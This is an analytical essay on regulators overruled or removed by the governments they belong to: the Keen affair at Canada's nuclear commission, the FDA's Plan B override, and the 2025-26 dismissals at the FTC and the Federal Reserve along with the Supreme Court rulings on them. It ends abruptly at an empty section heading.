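On Sunday AECL said it could supply the missing information by the end of Thursday 13 December. The cabinet did not wait for it, and on Monday issued a directive requiring the commission to take into account the health of Canadians who depend on nuclear substances for medical purposes. Brenda MacKenzie wrote in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 85* (2010) that no government had issued a directive to the commission before. The law allows directives only on broad policy, so the cabinet could not use one to order the commission to let the reactor restart.

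The directive reached Keen at eleven on Tuesday morning. That afternoon the government introduced an emergency bill. Keen and other witnesses answered questions in the House of Commons chamber, which the presiding member believed had not happened since the Second World War (openparliament.ca, 2007). Keen explained that the commission needed a complete safety case. The bill passed both houses with all-party support and became law on Wednesday 12 December, one day before AECL had promised to provide its information.

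The law allowed AECL to run the reactor for 120 days despite the licence conditions on the two pumps, as long as AECL itself was satisfied that this was safe. According to openparliament.ca, Liberal MP Michael Ignatieff had asked Keen whether a clause preserving her authority would help. The final law includes such a clause, which leaves the commission all its other powers over AECL.

By 17 December the reactor was powering up. Ten days later Lunn wrote to Keen that the affair had cast doubt on her "fundamental good judgement" and that he was considering recommending her removal as president. In an eight-page reply with a 27-page narrative attached, she pointed out that he had not accused her of personal misconduct. She said that comments by Harper, Clement and Lunn made a fair review by the cabinet seem impossible, and asked for a public inquiry or an independent review. Lunn did not answer.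 On 15 January 2008 the cabinet ended her presidency, stating that she no longer had its confidence. The order arrived at about ten in the evening, the night before she was due to testify before the committee.

### The patients and the pumps

The government had a serious case for restarting the reactor. Clement was "absolutely convinced that people would have died" without a restart. He testified that about 30,000 Canadians a week had scans that used isotopes and that the shutdown had cut the country's supply by 65 percent. His medical advisers estimated that about 10 percent of the affected patients faced life-and-death decisions, and that another 30 to 40 percent risked a wrong diagnosis or treatment without the right tests. If scans fell in proportion to supply, nearly 2,000 patients a week would face life-and-death decisions. Suppliers in Europe could raise their output by only 10 to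 15 percent, and not before the end of December.

Keen based her case on the probability of an accident, and told the committee that "safe enough is simply not good enough." She said that the international standard for an acceptable risk of nuclear fuel failure was one in a million, and that the risk at Chalk River with neither pump connected was one in a thousand.

Her comparison doesn't quite fit the choice that Parliament faced, because AECL was proposing to run the reactor with one pump connected, and the figure of one in a thousand was for none. Keen also didn't say what period her figures covered. If they were annual, the risk over 120 days would have been about one in 3,000, even with no pump connected. In a newspaper article, *Canada's Safety Watchdogs Can Learn Some New Tricks* (2007), John Waddington, a former director general at the commission, called the extra safety from connecting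 the second pump "not large". He described the reactor as a robust design that ran at low temperature and pressure and gave off about 5 percent of the heat of a typical nuclear power station.

Clement gave figures for the patients but none for the risk of an accident, so neither side compared the two dangers directly. Parliament's choice still looks reasonable on the available numbers, because a few months with one pump connected probably endangered fewer people than a few more weeks without isotopes. But the government may have made the shortage worse by reacting slowly. Catherine Bell, an opposition member, said that Lunn's department had received details on 30 November of the likely effect on supply, and Clement said that he heard only on 5 December.

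Whether Keen should have weighed the patients' needs herself is harder to answer. In its order, the cabinet accused her of failing to use "the means at her disposal", and the commission did have broad powers. It could change a licence on its own initiative, exempt an activity from the law under its regulations, and, in an emergency, make any order without a hearing that it thought necessary to protect health and safety. The law also required it to prevent unreasonable risks to health from the production or use of nuclear substances. Bradley Trost, a Conservative member of the committee, said that nothing in this wording excluded cancer patients who couldn't get their treatment.

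Keen answered that supplying isotopes had never been part of the commission's mandate, and that its own lawyers and independent counsel had agreed. She argued that the directive would have been unnecessary if the commission already had a duty to consider supply. MacKenzie argues instead that the directive could only clarify how the commission should use its existing powers, so the cabinet must have believed that the commission could already consider patients.

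Trost's reading of the law is plausible, and a bolder commission might have tried an emergency order. But if the commission had skipped the hearing, it would still have lacked the evidence a hearing would examine, because AECL had not yet handed over its safety case. Keen also could not have made the decision alone. Under the law the president votes only to break a tie, so the commission's caution came at least partly from its other members.

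The commission had also relied on AECL's assurances about the pumps for over a year, a weakness the cabinet's order did not mention. Cheryl Gallant, another Conservative member, said that the commission's inspectors had been on the site all that time and must have known. Keen denied this and said her staff had found the problem themselves while arranging an inspection. The commission's failure to notice a missing safety connection for 17 months was arguably better evidence of poor leadership than its reluctance to ignore the problem afterwards.

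### What Parliament overrode

The emergency law was an override, because it suspended the effect of the commission's decision to require two connected pumps. MacKenzie denies that it overturned a licensing decision, on the grounds that the conditions in AECL's licence remained valid. That is legally correct, but a company that may ignore a condition is no longer bound by it. The law was also a bypass, since the commission had not yet ruled on running the reactor with one pump, and Parliament settled the question without waiting for a ruling.

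Neither is much evidence of how strong the commission was. Parliament had created it and could change its rules, and almost any regulator would lose to a legislature in which every party opposed it. Waddington, who wanted the commission to stay independent of the government, applauded Parliament for examining the risks itself but said that overriding the regulator was a bad way to ensure nuclear safety.

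The days before the law was passed reveal more about the commission's authority. A minister asked for a restart by telephone, and the commission kept to its procedure. The cabinet could not order it to approve a restart, and the directive could only tell it what to consider. The government had no majority in the Commons, so it then needed opposition votes to pass the law. The commission therefore had some authority against the minister, but none against a united Parliament. Even its authority against the minister is slightly uncertain, because AECL was keeping the reactor shut itself, and nobody found out whether the commission could have stopped an operator determined to restart it.

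### One appointment, two kinds of tenure

The cabinet had removed Keen as president but left her on the commission at about the same pay. The Federal Court had to decide only whether the removal was lawful. The answer depended on a gap in the Nuclear Safety and Control Act, the law that created the commission.

Under the act, each permanent member serves "during good behaviour" for up to five years, and the cabinet may remove a member only for cause. US law gives members of some federal commissions similar removal protection. The act lets the cabinet name one of the members as president, without specifying how that appointment can end. A general statute on interpreting Canadian laws fills such gaps. Unless the law or their appointment provides otherwise, public officials serve "during pleasure", which means for as long as the government wants them.

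The appointment document that Keen received in 2000, issued in the name of the Queen, likewise made her a member during good behavior and president "during Our Pleasure". The judge, Roger Hughes, wrote on 7 April 2009, "It could not be more clear."

Her lawyers offered several reasons to read the law differently. They said officials had told her in interviews that the presidency was protected, but Hughes found too little evidence of this, and her lawyer conceded that the officials couldn't have bound the government anyway. The lawyers also pointed to her five-year term, but it applied only to her membership of the commission. They cited Canada's duties under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty, but Hughes found nothing in it about how a regulator's president may lose office.

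Their best argument was that the two posts were so intertwined that the protection for one must cover the other, and that the head of a body that acts much like a court should be as secure as its members. But a court had rejected the same reasoning in a 1987 case, after the government removed the vice-chairman of the Immigration Appeal Board from that post but left him on the board as a member. The law on that board had the same gap, and an appeals court had upheld the ruling. Hughes called the precedent "a complete answer".

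Someone who serves at pleasure still has a right to be warned of a dismissal and to respond. Lunn's letter gave Keen that warning, and she replied. The cabinet stated in its order that it had "carefully considered" her reply, and courts do not investigate whether such a statement is true. A government that had already decided could therefore meet the requirement by waiting a week or so before acting.

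Hughes also considered what would have followed if the presidency had carried the same protection from removal as membership. He thought it "quite clear" that the government had not given adequate grounds, that Keen's reply rebutted any suggestion of bad behavior, and that the lack of further discussion or an inquiry was unfair. He wondered why the government had kept her as a member if it believed she had behaved badly. Keen would apparently have won the case if the law had given the president that protection.

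The practical value of the court challenge is less certain. The court ruled almost 15 months after Keen's removal as president. She had resigned from the commission in September 2008, writing that she could not continue in a "demoted position", and by the hearing she no longer sought to be reinstated as president. The government's lawyers argued that the case had become pointless. Hughes heard it anyway, because Keen might still sue for damages and the ruling could affect many other officials. A win would have vindicated her and perhaps brought her some money, but someone else was already running the commission.

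### The review of August 2007

Four months before the crisis, the commission had published a study of its own independence. It had hired the Institute On Governance, which specializes in how public bodies are run, to write it. *Regulatory Independence*, dated 31 March 2007, finds that the law provided "a strong legal framework" and that the commission had developed good habits to go with it. For example, the president refused calls from companies once the commission had announced a hearing on their licences, and kept notes of her meetings with them. Her chief of staff explained the commission's independence to new ministers' aides.

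| What the review found | What happened in the winter of 2007 to 2008 |
|---|---|
| The cabinet can remove members only for cause, "including the President" | The cabinet removed the president because it had lost confidence in her |
| Neither the minister nor the cabinet has a role in the commission's decisions | Lunn asked for a hearing to approve a restart, and the cabinet issued a directive the same weekend or just after |
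| The cabinet may issue directives on broad policy | It issued its first, and introduced a bill within hours of delivering it |
| The commission should write down its good practices, train its staff and explain itself better to the public | None of this bore on the president's tenure |

The court later showed that the first finding was wrong. The mistake is easy to understand, because the section of the law that protects members also provides for the president, who is one of them. But anyone who checked Keen's letter of appointment would have seen it.

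Keen evidently missed the problem too. She thought the Institute hadn't defined independence well enough, so she added a signed legal note. In it she explained that the government could remove members only for cause, and that serving at pleasure would have meant "considerably less institutional independence". She didn't mention that she held the presidency at pleasure.

The review's researchers did consider dismissal in general. They cited advice from the literature that a senior regulator should have a fixed term and "strict rules for dismissal", and they warned that governments could use their power over appointments to influence decisions. They then found what looked like a strict rule in the Canadian law and moved on to communication. They had relied on documents and on interviews with the commission's staff, who had never seen a government try to remove a president.

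Canada's official report to the other members of the nuclear safety convention, published in September 2007, was also reassuring. According to MacKenzie, it declared that Canada was fully meeting its obligations, and it described how the cabinet appoints the regulator's president but not how it could remove one. A 2003 handbook from the International Atomic Energy Agency had warned that a regulator's head who can be dismissed without cause is less independent, in reality and in appearance. A reviewer could therefore have found this weakness without a crisis by asking what it would take to dismiss the president and checking the paperwork.

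Keen kept a written record of Lunn's first call, as she did with all calls from ministers, and had a colleague with her for the second. This helped her describe the pressure in detail afterwards, but it couldn't stop the minister from calling or the cabinet from removing her. The commission also depended on the government's justice department for its lawyers. Keen testified that it lost their services on the morning of 10 December, just as it was about to receive the first directive in its history.

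### Changing the rule and removing the president

The government treated the emergency law as support for the removal. Clement told the committee that Parliament had decided Keen "got it wrong", and that the cabinet had concluded from this that the commission needed new leadership. Members who had voted for the law disagreed. Claude DeBellefeuille of the Bloc Québécois said that her party had chosen the lesser of two evils and had never doubted Keen's competence. On the night of the vote, Libby Davies of the New Democratic Party had complained that nobody had answered "a whole bunch of questions". The law contains no criticism of the commission. In MacKenzie's reading, Parliament weighed patients' needs against the safety concern about the pumps and took responsibility for the result.

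Parliament's act was also much narrower than Keen's removal. It covered one reactor and a few conditions for 120 days, after a public debate in which Keen could speak. The removal had no end date, and it could influence every later decision on every reactor in the country because future presidents would know about it. It also did not help the patients, since the reactor had been running for weeks by then.

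Lunn's explanation makes the removal look worse. In his letter of 27 December he wrote that Parliament had acted because the commission did not change its approach after the directive. But Keen received the directive only hours before the government introduced the bill, which was already drafted, so the commission had no chance to respond to it. MacKenzie calls Lunn's account "peculiar", and the cabinet left it out of its final order, citing instead the long shutdown and a failure of leadership.

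There were also signs of political distrust. A Liberal government had appointed Keen, and during the debate on the emergency bill a Conservative member asked her to confirm that she had once been a senior official in a department run by the opposition's House leader. This is weak evidence of a political motive, because career civil servants work under whichever party is in power and members of Parliament ask many kinds of questions. The government's claim that trust had really broken down is at least as plausible. Keen had not spoken to Lunn for over a year before December, and some members suspected that the commission and AECL could not work together.

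MacKenzie argues that, in principle, a government should be able to replace the president. The president chairs hearings, serves as the commission's chief executive, directs its staff, sets spending priorities and chooses which members hear a case. An unelected official with these powers for five years, whom nobody could remove for setting the wrong priorities, would have a lot of control over nuclear policy. But MacKenzie cannot believe that the threat of removal would never affect how a president votes, and the president's vote counts only when it decides the case. She concludes that the government could never convince people that it had dismissed Keen for her management and not for keeping the reactor shut.

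Sheila Fraser, Canada's auditor general, had spoken publicly of a chill in the public service after the dismissal. She told the committee that she was concerned about the independence of regulators in general and had not investigated this case. Keen said people were calling her at home to offer support, but not from their offices. These calls can't show whether any regulator decided a case differently. A chill of this kind would be hard to detect, because a regulator who gives way early never comes into open conflict with a minister.

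The removal therefore matters more than the override for the commission's future authority. The commission can still refuse a minister after losing to Parliament on one reactor, but a president who remembers January 2008 may hesitate to do so, even though the law on licences hasn't changed.

MacKenzie suggests several ways to reduce the danger. Parliament could split the presidency from the job of chief executive, so that the person leading the hearings is secure in office and the person managing the budget answers to the government. The commission could hear important cases with an odd number of voting members, which would make the president's casting vote unnecessary. Keen's successor, Michael Binder, told a committee in June 2008 that he invited every member to every meeting so nobody could accuse him of picking a favorable panel. The cabinet could also protect a president without a new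 law by writing "during good behaviour" into the order of appointment. MacKenzie advises against doing only that, because the president would keep all the office's present powers and the government could hardly ever remove them from the post.

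## The US health secretary overrules the drug regulator, 2011 to 2013

On 7 December 2011 Kathleen Sebelius, the US health secretary, ordered the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to refuse an application it had decided to approve. The application would have let girls under 17 buy Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. Margaret Hamburg, the FDA's commissioner, obeyed but published her disagreement the same day. She kept her post, unlike Keen, whom Canada's cabinet had removed. Eighteen months later, after a federal judge had intervened, the FDA approved the drug for all ages.

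### Whose decision it was

The FDA decides whether medicines are safe and effective enough to sell, and whether patients need a prescription for them. It oversees drug companies, but like the Canadian commission, it can also come into conflict with the government it belongs to. Here the FDA is the overseer, and Sebelius and President Obama are the leadership.

The health secretary has the ultimate authority to let a company sell a prescription drug over the counter, according to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2005). The secretary delegates this authority to the commissioner, who delegates it further. In ordinary cases the directors of the reviewing offices decide, on the assumption that their superiors agree. On this reading, a secretary who disagrees can take the decision back.

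Edward Korman, the federal judge who later heard the case, thought it "hardly clear" that Sebelius had the power to give the order. In his April 2013 judgment, *Memorandum & Order*, he pointed out that Congress made the secretary responsible for carrying out the drug law "through the Commissioner". The secretary's written delegation also reserved no right to step in on over-the-counter approvals. And since 1988 the commissioner has been a presidential appointee, whom the secretary can't dismiss. Korman didn't have to settle the question, because he found Sebelius's decision unlawful even if she had the power to make it.

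### The refusal of 2004

The FDA had already been through a conflict over Plan B, an older version of the drug. Plan B was two pills taken 12 hours apart, with the same total dose as the later single pill. Both versions work best soon after intercourse, so a patient who first has to find a doctor may lose much of the benefit.

In April 2003 the maker of Plan B applied to sell it without a prescription. That December the FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favor, and its own reviewers agreed. On 6 May 2004 the acting director of the FDA's drug center refused the application, citing a lack of evidence about girls under 16, and to an outsider this looked like an ordinary regulatory decision.

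Members of Congress asked GAO to investigate. It found four unusual things about the refusal:

- The directors of the two reviewing offices opposed it, as did the official above them. None of the three signed the letter, so the acting director signed it himself.
- Senior managers took the decision away from the reviewing offices. Reviewers said they learned of this in January 2004, about three months before they finished their reviews.
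- Officials disagreed about when the managers had made up their minds. Several recalled hearing months in advance that the answer would be no. The acting director said he decided only in the last few weeks, though he had been "90 percent sure" in January.
- The reasoning was new. The acting director feared that easy access to the pill might encourage younger teenagers to take sexual risks, and he would not apply findings about older teenagers to them. Four days before the refusal, he was still asking a colleague for help with the wording on cognitive development.

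His worry about the evidence had some basis. Only 29 of the 585 participants in the main study were aged 14 to 16, and none were younger. One reviewer who favored approval still thought the sample was too small to show much about risky behavior. But the FDA had long applied findings about older patients to adolescents, and 82 percent of the participants aged 16 or under took the second pill correctly, compared with 78 percent of the older ones.

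The FDA objected to GAO's findings, arguing, for example, that senior managers were likely to get involved in any controversial decision. GAO answered that all the precedents the FDA had offered concerned prescription drugs, and that the acting director had called his rationale unprecedented for an over-the-counter application.

GAO looked only at events inside the FDA and at its dealings with the manufacturer. Leaving out the FDA's contacts with the rest of the government turned out to be a large omission. In an earlier ruling in the same litigation, in 2009, Korman found that the FDA had given in to White House pressure that came through the commissioner's office.

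If he was right, the 2004 conflict was much like the one in 2011, with the FDA's scientists opposing politicians. But in 2004 the politicians won before the FDA announced anything, so the agency presented the result as its own decision. The scientists dissented in internal memos. One official, Susan Wood, made her dissent public by resigning in August 2005 over the continued delays, as the Los Angeles Times' *FDA’s Actions on Pill Faulted* recounts. It took auditors and a lawsuit five years to establish roughly what had happened.

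### The override of 2011

By 2011 women aged 17 and over could buy either version at a pharmacy counter if they showed identification. That February Teva, the maker of Plan B One-Step, applied to sell it to all ages without a prescription. The FDA's drug center concluded that adolescents could use it properly without help from a doctor or pharmacist. Hamburg (2011) wrote in *Statement from FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, M.D. on Plan B One-Step* that she had reviewed the data herself and agreed that there was "science-based evidence" for approval. She added that she had received a memo from Sebelius that morning and that the FDA had refused Teva's application, as the secretary directed.

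In the memo, Sebelius objected that Teva's studies did not cover every age at which a girl might buy the pill. About 10 percent of girls can become pregnant by the age of 11.1, she wrote, and girls that young think and behave differently from older teenagers. But in *A Statement by U.S. Department of Health and Human Services Secretary Kathleen Sebelius*, she accepted that science had confirmed the pill was safe and effective "with appropriate use". Obama backed her the next day, saying that a 10- or 11-year-old should not be able to buy such a medicine "alongside bubble gum or batteries".

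Korman read the law on over-the-counter drugs as requiring only that customers can understand how to use a drug safely and effectively. Sebelius's reasons were weak by that standard, though it's reasonable to think that an elected government should have a say in what children can buy. The FDA had told Teva that it didn't need to recruit a minimum number of 11- to 13-year-olds, because so few of them use emergency contraception. Sebelius then refused the application for lack of data on girls that young. Korman estimated that fewer than 200,000 11-year-old girls could become pregnant, and cited a study in which fewer than 3 percent of girls under 13 were sexually active. These figures imply fewer than about 6,000 potential customers aged 11.

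Sebelius also never explained why girls of 13 to 16 should need a prescription. Her lawyers replied that Teva had applied only for approval for all ages. Korman found that she could have granted part of the application anyway. The FDA had relied on a warning on the label for drugs it considered unsuitable for teenagers, such as the diet pill Alli.

Korman called Sebelius's motive "obviously political". His direct evidence was fairly thin, mainly press reports, a medical journal's editorial and the approaching election. He also held it against her that she had not filed a sworn statement explaining herself. The gaps in her reasoning are a stronger argument against her decision than the guesses about her motive.

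Sebelius seems to have been the first health secretary to overrule the FDA. RAPS's *Lawsuit Seeks to Overturn Sebelius' Decision, Allow Wider 'Morning-After-Pill' Access* relays a Reuters report that the department had never before overruled one of the agency's scientific recommendations. The New York Times, which Korman quotes, more carefully called it the first time a cabinet member had "publicly countermanded" the agency. The word "publicly" is needed after 2004, because nobody can count how many times an FDA manager heard what the White House wanted and refused a drug in the agency's name.

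### A lawsuit about the other pill

Teva could have challenged the refusal in a federal appeals court, but it chose to negotiate. In March 2012 it asked to sell the single pill without a prescription to customers aged 15 and over who could show identification. About 99 percent of its customers were at least 15, so the age limit would barely reduce sales. The deal would also put its product on the open shelves while competitors' pills stayed behind the pharmacy counter.

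The override might well have stood if only Teva had been able to go to court. But in 2001 a group of individuals and organizations had filed a citizen petition, a formal request open to anyone, asking the FDA to make the two-pill version available without a prescription. The FDA refused in 2006. In 2009 Korman overturned that refusal, ordered the FDA to let 17-year-olds buy the drug, and told it to reconsider access for younger girls. He left the rest to the FDA because Congress had given it such decisions and a new president had just nominated new leaders for it.

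The FDA took almost three more years to answer, and refused again on 12 December 2011, five days after Sebelius's order. Korman had no power to review the order itself, but he could review the refusal of the petition. He concluded that the order had made the refusal inevitable, since the petitioners lacked the same data on young girls that Teva had lacked. On 5 April 2013 he gave the FDA 30 days to make this type of emergency contraceptive available without a prescription, to customers of any age and in any shop. If the FDA really believed that the two versions differed, it could limit the change to the one-pill version. After what he called an "administrative agency filibuster", he refused to send the matter back to the FDA a second time.

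The government resisted for two more months. On 30 April the FDA approved Teva's proposal for customers aged 15 and over, and the next day the government gave notice of appeal. Korman refused to suspend his order during the appeal. In its *Motion Information Statement* (2013) to the appeals court, the government argued that he had exceeded his jurisdiction by granting relief on a drug that was not before him, and that the FDA could not make the change without formal rulemaking.

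These were serious objections, and the appeals court may have thought so too. On 5 June the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2013) suspended the order for the single pill but not for the two-pill version, without explaining the difference. This was awkward for the government, because girls of any age could now buy the version with the more complicated instructions, while the simpler one, which the FDA's scientists had wanted to approve, remained restricted.

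Five days later the government offered to grant the petition for the single pill and to drop its appeal, and Korman accepted in a *Memorandum* (2013) of 12 June. The FDA announced the approval on 20 June in *FDA Approves Plan B One-Step Emergency Contraceptive For Use Without A Prescription* (2013), and gave compliance with the court's order as its reason. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, observed that this returned the FDA to its position of 7 December 2011.

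The court therefore acted as an outside enforcer, though the FDA had not asked it to. Hamburg was a defendant, and the government's lawyers spent more than a year defending a refusal that her scientists had opposed. Because the government withdrew its appeal, no higher court ruled on whether Korman had gone too far or whether a secretary may overrule the commissioner. A later secretary could try to overrule the FDA again, and the agency would be protected only if someone outside it had a reason to sue and a court could review the decision.

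### Obeying on the record

The FDA's defeat is fairly strong evidence that it had no real authority against a determined secretary. Sebelius stopped the approval in a day, even though the reviewers had finished their work and the commissioner agreed with them. The defeat therefore did not result from poor preparation or internal division, as overseers' defeats sometimes do.

Hamburg obeyed Sebelius, so she did not test how secure her own position was. Korman noted that if Hamburg had refused, Obama would have had to dismiss her or overrule Sebelius. He publicly supported Sebelius, so Hamburg would probably have lost that dispute too. Because she gave the president no reason to remove her, the fact that she stayed in office is little evidence of how secure she was. It does show that he was willing to tolerate a commissioner who disagreed in public. RAPS's *Hamburg Discusses Plan B Decision,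 Lawsuit Against Agency* (2012) reports that she was still in office two months later and discussed the overruled decision in a radio interview.

Her statement was useful in court. Judges usually defer to an agency on scientific questions, and the government asked Korman to do so here. Because Hamburg had published the FDA's conclusion, he could answer that he was deferring to the FDA and that Sebelius had ignored its expertise. When he refused to suspend his ruling, in a second *Memorandum & Order* (2013), he quoted Hamburg's statement and wrote that he "completely agreed" with her. He might have reached the same result from the reviewers' files, but he would have found it harder to say what the agency as a whole believed.

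Without her statement, the public record might have resembled the FDA's letter refusing the petition. In the ten-page letter, the FDA claimed that it needed more data before it could let girls under 17 buy Plan B without a prescription. Korman dismissed most of the letter as "filler", meant to give the impression that the agency had made the decision itself.

### Approvals and deadlines

Drug regulators often report how many products they approve and how quickly, but readers could not have learned from either figure that the health secretary could overrule the FDA.

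An override takes no longer than an honest refusal and may be quicker. The FDA first aimed to decide on Plan B by 22 February 2004, then extended the target to 21 May when the manufacturer sent in a new analysis that reviewers had requested. The refusal came on 6 May, so a table of review times would list it as 15 days early. The refusal of December 2011 came about ten months after Teva applied, roughly the time the FDA had first allowed itself for the 2003 application.

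The petition took twelve years, which is long enough to justify suspicion. But the delay alone couldn't show whether the cause was political pressure, a lack of staff or a difficult scientific question.

Approval counts would also have been misleading. The FDA widened access to emergency contraception in 2006, in 2009 and twice in 2013. In a yearly total, these approvals would look like the steady work of an agency that made its own decisions, but court orders led to the lower age limit in 2009 and the second approval in 2013. The two refusals would appear to be the FDA's own because the agency issued both letters.

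GAO examined the 68 applications to move a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale that the FDA decided between 1994 and 2004. Advisory committees considered 23 of them, and Plan B was the only one the FDA refused after a committee had recommended approval. The FDA issued 94 decision letters on the 68 applications, and the head of the drug center signed only the one refusing Plan B.

An observer in 2005 could have inferred from these comparisons that senior officials would overrule the FDA's scientists if the subject was sensitive enough, but not how often they would do so, because apparently only one of the 68 applications had tested the scientists' authority.

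## The president, the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Reserve, 2025 to 2026

Margaret Hamburg obeyed the health secretary's order, so nobody found out whether the president would have dismissed her for refusing. In 2025 President Trump did dismiss members of two federal bodies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Reserve (the Fed). The FTC is the business regulator whose cases Weingast and Moran studied, and the Fed is the central bank, which sets interest rates and supervises banks. Members of both had legal protection against removal. Both disputes reached the Supreme Court, which ruled on them on the same day, 29 June 2026, in opinions by Chief Justice John Roberts. The FTC commissioner lost, while the Fed governor kept her seat, at least for now.

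In both conflicts the regulator is the overseer and the president is the leadership. Trump tried to remove people who would make each body's future decisions, rather than override a particular decision.

### Two laws and a precedent

Presidents can dismiss most senior executive branch officials at will, but Congress restricted their power to remove members of many boards and commissions that run agencies. The FTC has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and by statute the president may remove them only "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Fed has seven governors with 14-year terms. Each serves out the term "unless sooner removed for cause by the President", and the statute doesn't define cause.

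On its face, the FTC's wording is stricter because it lists three kinds of failure in the job, while the Fed's "cause" could cover much more. Lisa Cook, the Fed governor whom Trump dismissed, argued that "cause" should mean little more than the grounds listed in statutes like the FTC's. The Supreme Court rejected that narrow reading.

The FTC also had a famous precedent of its own. President Roosevelt had dismissed one of its commissioners, William Humphrey, without stating a cause, and in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful. Nine years earlier, in a case about a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, it had ruled that presidents may dismiss executive officials at will. So it had to explain why the FTC was different. It reasoned that the commission's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", closer to that of a court or a legislature,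 and that the commission held no part of the executive power. (Humphrey was dead by then, and his executor was suing for unpaid salary. The best-known victory for removal protection never put anyone back in office.)

Courts at first applied the precedent broadly to agencies with several members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Supreme Court later became less supportive of it. Ballotpedia's *U.S. Supreme Court rules 6-3 for presidential removal of independent agency commissioners* traces the cases, including two from 2020 and 2021 in which the justices struck down removal protections for directors who led agencies alone. One of those agencies was the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose director later played a part in Cook's case.

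### Two dismissals

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic members and two Republicans. The departing chair resigned, as is customary, leaving two members from each party. In March Trump removed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), he told them that their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities and cited his authority under Article II of the Constitution, but did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Both sued. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Bedoya then formally resigned and the district court dismissed his claims, so only Slaughter's case continued.

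Trump took a different approach with Cook, who joined the Fed's board in 2022 and whose term runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the housing finance agency, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud, alleging that in 2021 she had claimed two homes simultaneously as her principal residence to get better loans. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted that "Cook must resign, now!!!" On 25 August he announced he was dismissing her for cause. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) describes this as the first attempt to fire a governor in the Fed's 111 years.

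Cook denies the allegation, and nobody has proved it. She argues that Trump wants to remove her to force the central bank to cut interest rates. Her accuser, Pulte, had little independence from the president, who has been able to dismiss the housing agency's director at will since the 2021 ruling. The accusation could still be true, but the president could punish Pulte for being too cautious and had no easy way to punish Cook.

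Slaughter and Cook both won in the lower courts. In July 2025 a district judge ordered the government to let Slaughter do her job, and on 2 September an appeals court left the order in force. On 22 September the Supreme Court suspended the order in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025) until it could decide the case. Three justices dissented. Justice Elena Kagan objected that the majority was using temporary orders to allow what the Court's own precedent still forbade.

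Cook's case was slightly behind. A district judge blocked her removal a few weeks after Trump announced it, and in mid-September an appeals court refused to lift the block. The government then asked the Supreme Court to lift it. On 1 October the justices deferred the request until they had heard argument in January, according to a notice in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2025). This left Cook in her post, nine days after the same court had kept another official out of hers.

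### Who should the commission answer to?

The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against Slaughter. Roberts's opinion starts from the first sentence of Article II, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. No president can carry out all the laws alone, so Congress creates departments, and the officials who run them exercise the president's power. In 1789, James Madison described the result as a chain of dependence, in which officials depend on the president and the president depends on the community. If officials can defy the president and keep their posts, the chain breaks, and voters no longer know whom to blame for a bad decision.

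Roberts then applied this to the FTC. The commission enforces more than 80 statutes, writes rules with the force of law and collects billions of dollars in civil penalties. Roberts found it hard to call that anything other than executive power. The Court had already said in 1988 that even the powers the FTC held in 1935 would count as executive "at least to some degree". *Humphrey's Executor* therefore rested on a description of the commission that the Court no longer accepted. Roberts wrote that if anything was left of the precedent, the Court was overruling it.

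Slaughter had argued that Congress may reasonably decide to protect some officials from dismissal. Roberts replied that this argument had no obvious limit, because Congress could extend the same protection to the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department. He also doubted that such agencies were ever independent, arguing that they often just become more obedient to Congress when freed from the president. Weingast and Moran's findings about the FTC and its Senate subcommittee are decent evidence for this.

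Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the dissent, which Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined. According to the ABA Journal, she argued that Congress had created many agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise and technical knowledge, and that the ruling would upset their structure. She wrote that the only thing that seemed clear about the future was that "chaos will follow". Slaughter had argued in an interview, quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*, that the threat of dismissal would expose regulators to political pressure and to corrupt attempts to influence policy.

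Both sides want these officials to answer to someone elected, but they disagree about whether Congress, which is also elected, may limit the president's control over some of them. The majority has a good point that voters should be able to remove whoever is responsible for an agency that can fine companies billions. But voters choose a president every four years on dozens of issues, and they are unlikely to notice if the FTC goes easy on one company because the president likes its owner. A commissioner with a secure job could refuse a request for that kind of favor, but after *Slaughter* the president can immediately fire a commissioner who refuses.

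The ruling had effects well beyond one commissioner's case. Trump had also dismissed Democratic members of agencies that protect people from workplace discrimination and unsafe products, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. The two dismissals at the FTC had removed its last Democrats.

### What Cook won

The Court decided Cook's case by five votes to four. It was ruling on a request to remove her while her lawsuit continued, so it did not finally decide whether Trump may dismiss her. The government had three main arguments, and Roberts rejected them all:

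- Judges may not review the president's view of what counts as cause.
- If they may, almost any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence is enough.
- Even if the dismissal was unlawful, judges may not keep a governor in office while the case is running.

He wrote that accepting any one of these would in effect let the president dismiss governors at will. He called for a "substantial threshold" for cause, which would depend partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it related to the governor's duties.

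But the ruling itself rests on the narrower ground that Cook had received neither notice nor a hearing. The Court had said in 1901 and 1903 that an official with a fixed term must have both before removal, and Congress wrote the Fed's statute a decade later. At a minimum, Roberts wrote, the government owed her some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The government suggested that Trump's social media post was sufficient notice, but Roberts disagreed because the post didn't clearly state the charge or invite a reply. The hearing could be modest, however, and an exchange of letters might be enough.

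Linda Keen had much the same right in Canada, but she still lost the presidency of the nuclear commission. Cook's position is better mainly because American judges will also consider whether the cause for removal is good enough, which Canadian judges did not do for an official serving at pleasure. No court has yet applied that test to the established facts of Cook's case.

### A second attempt

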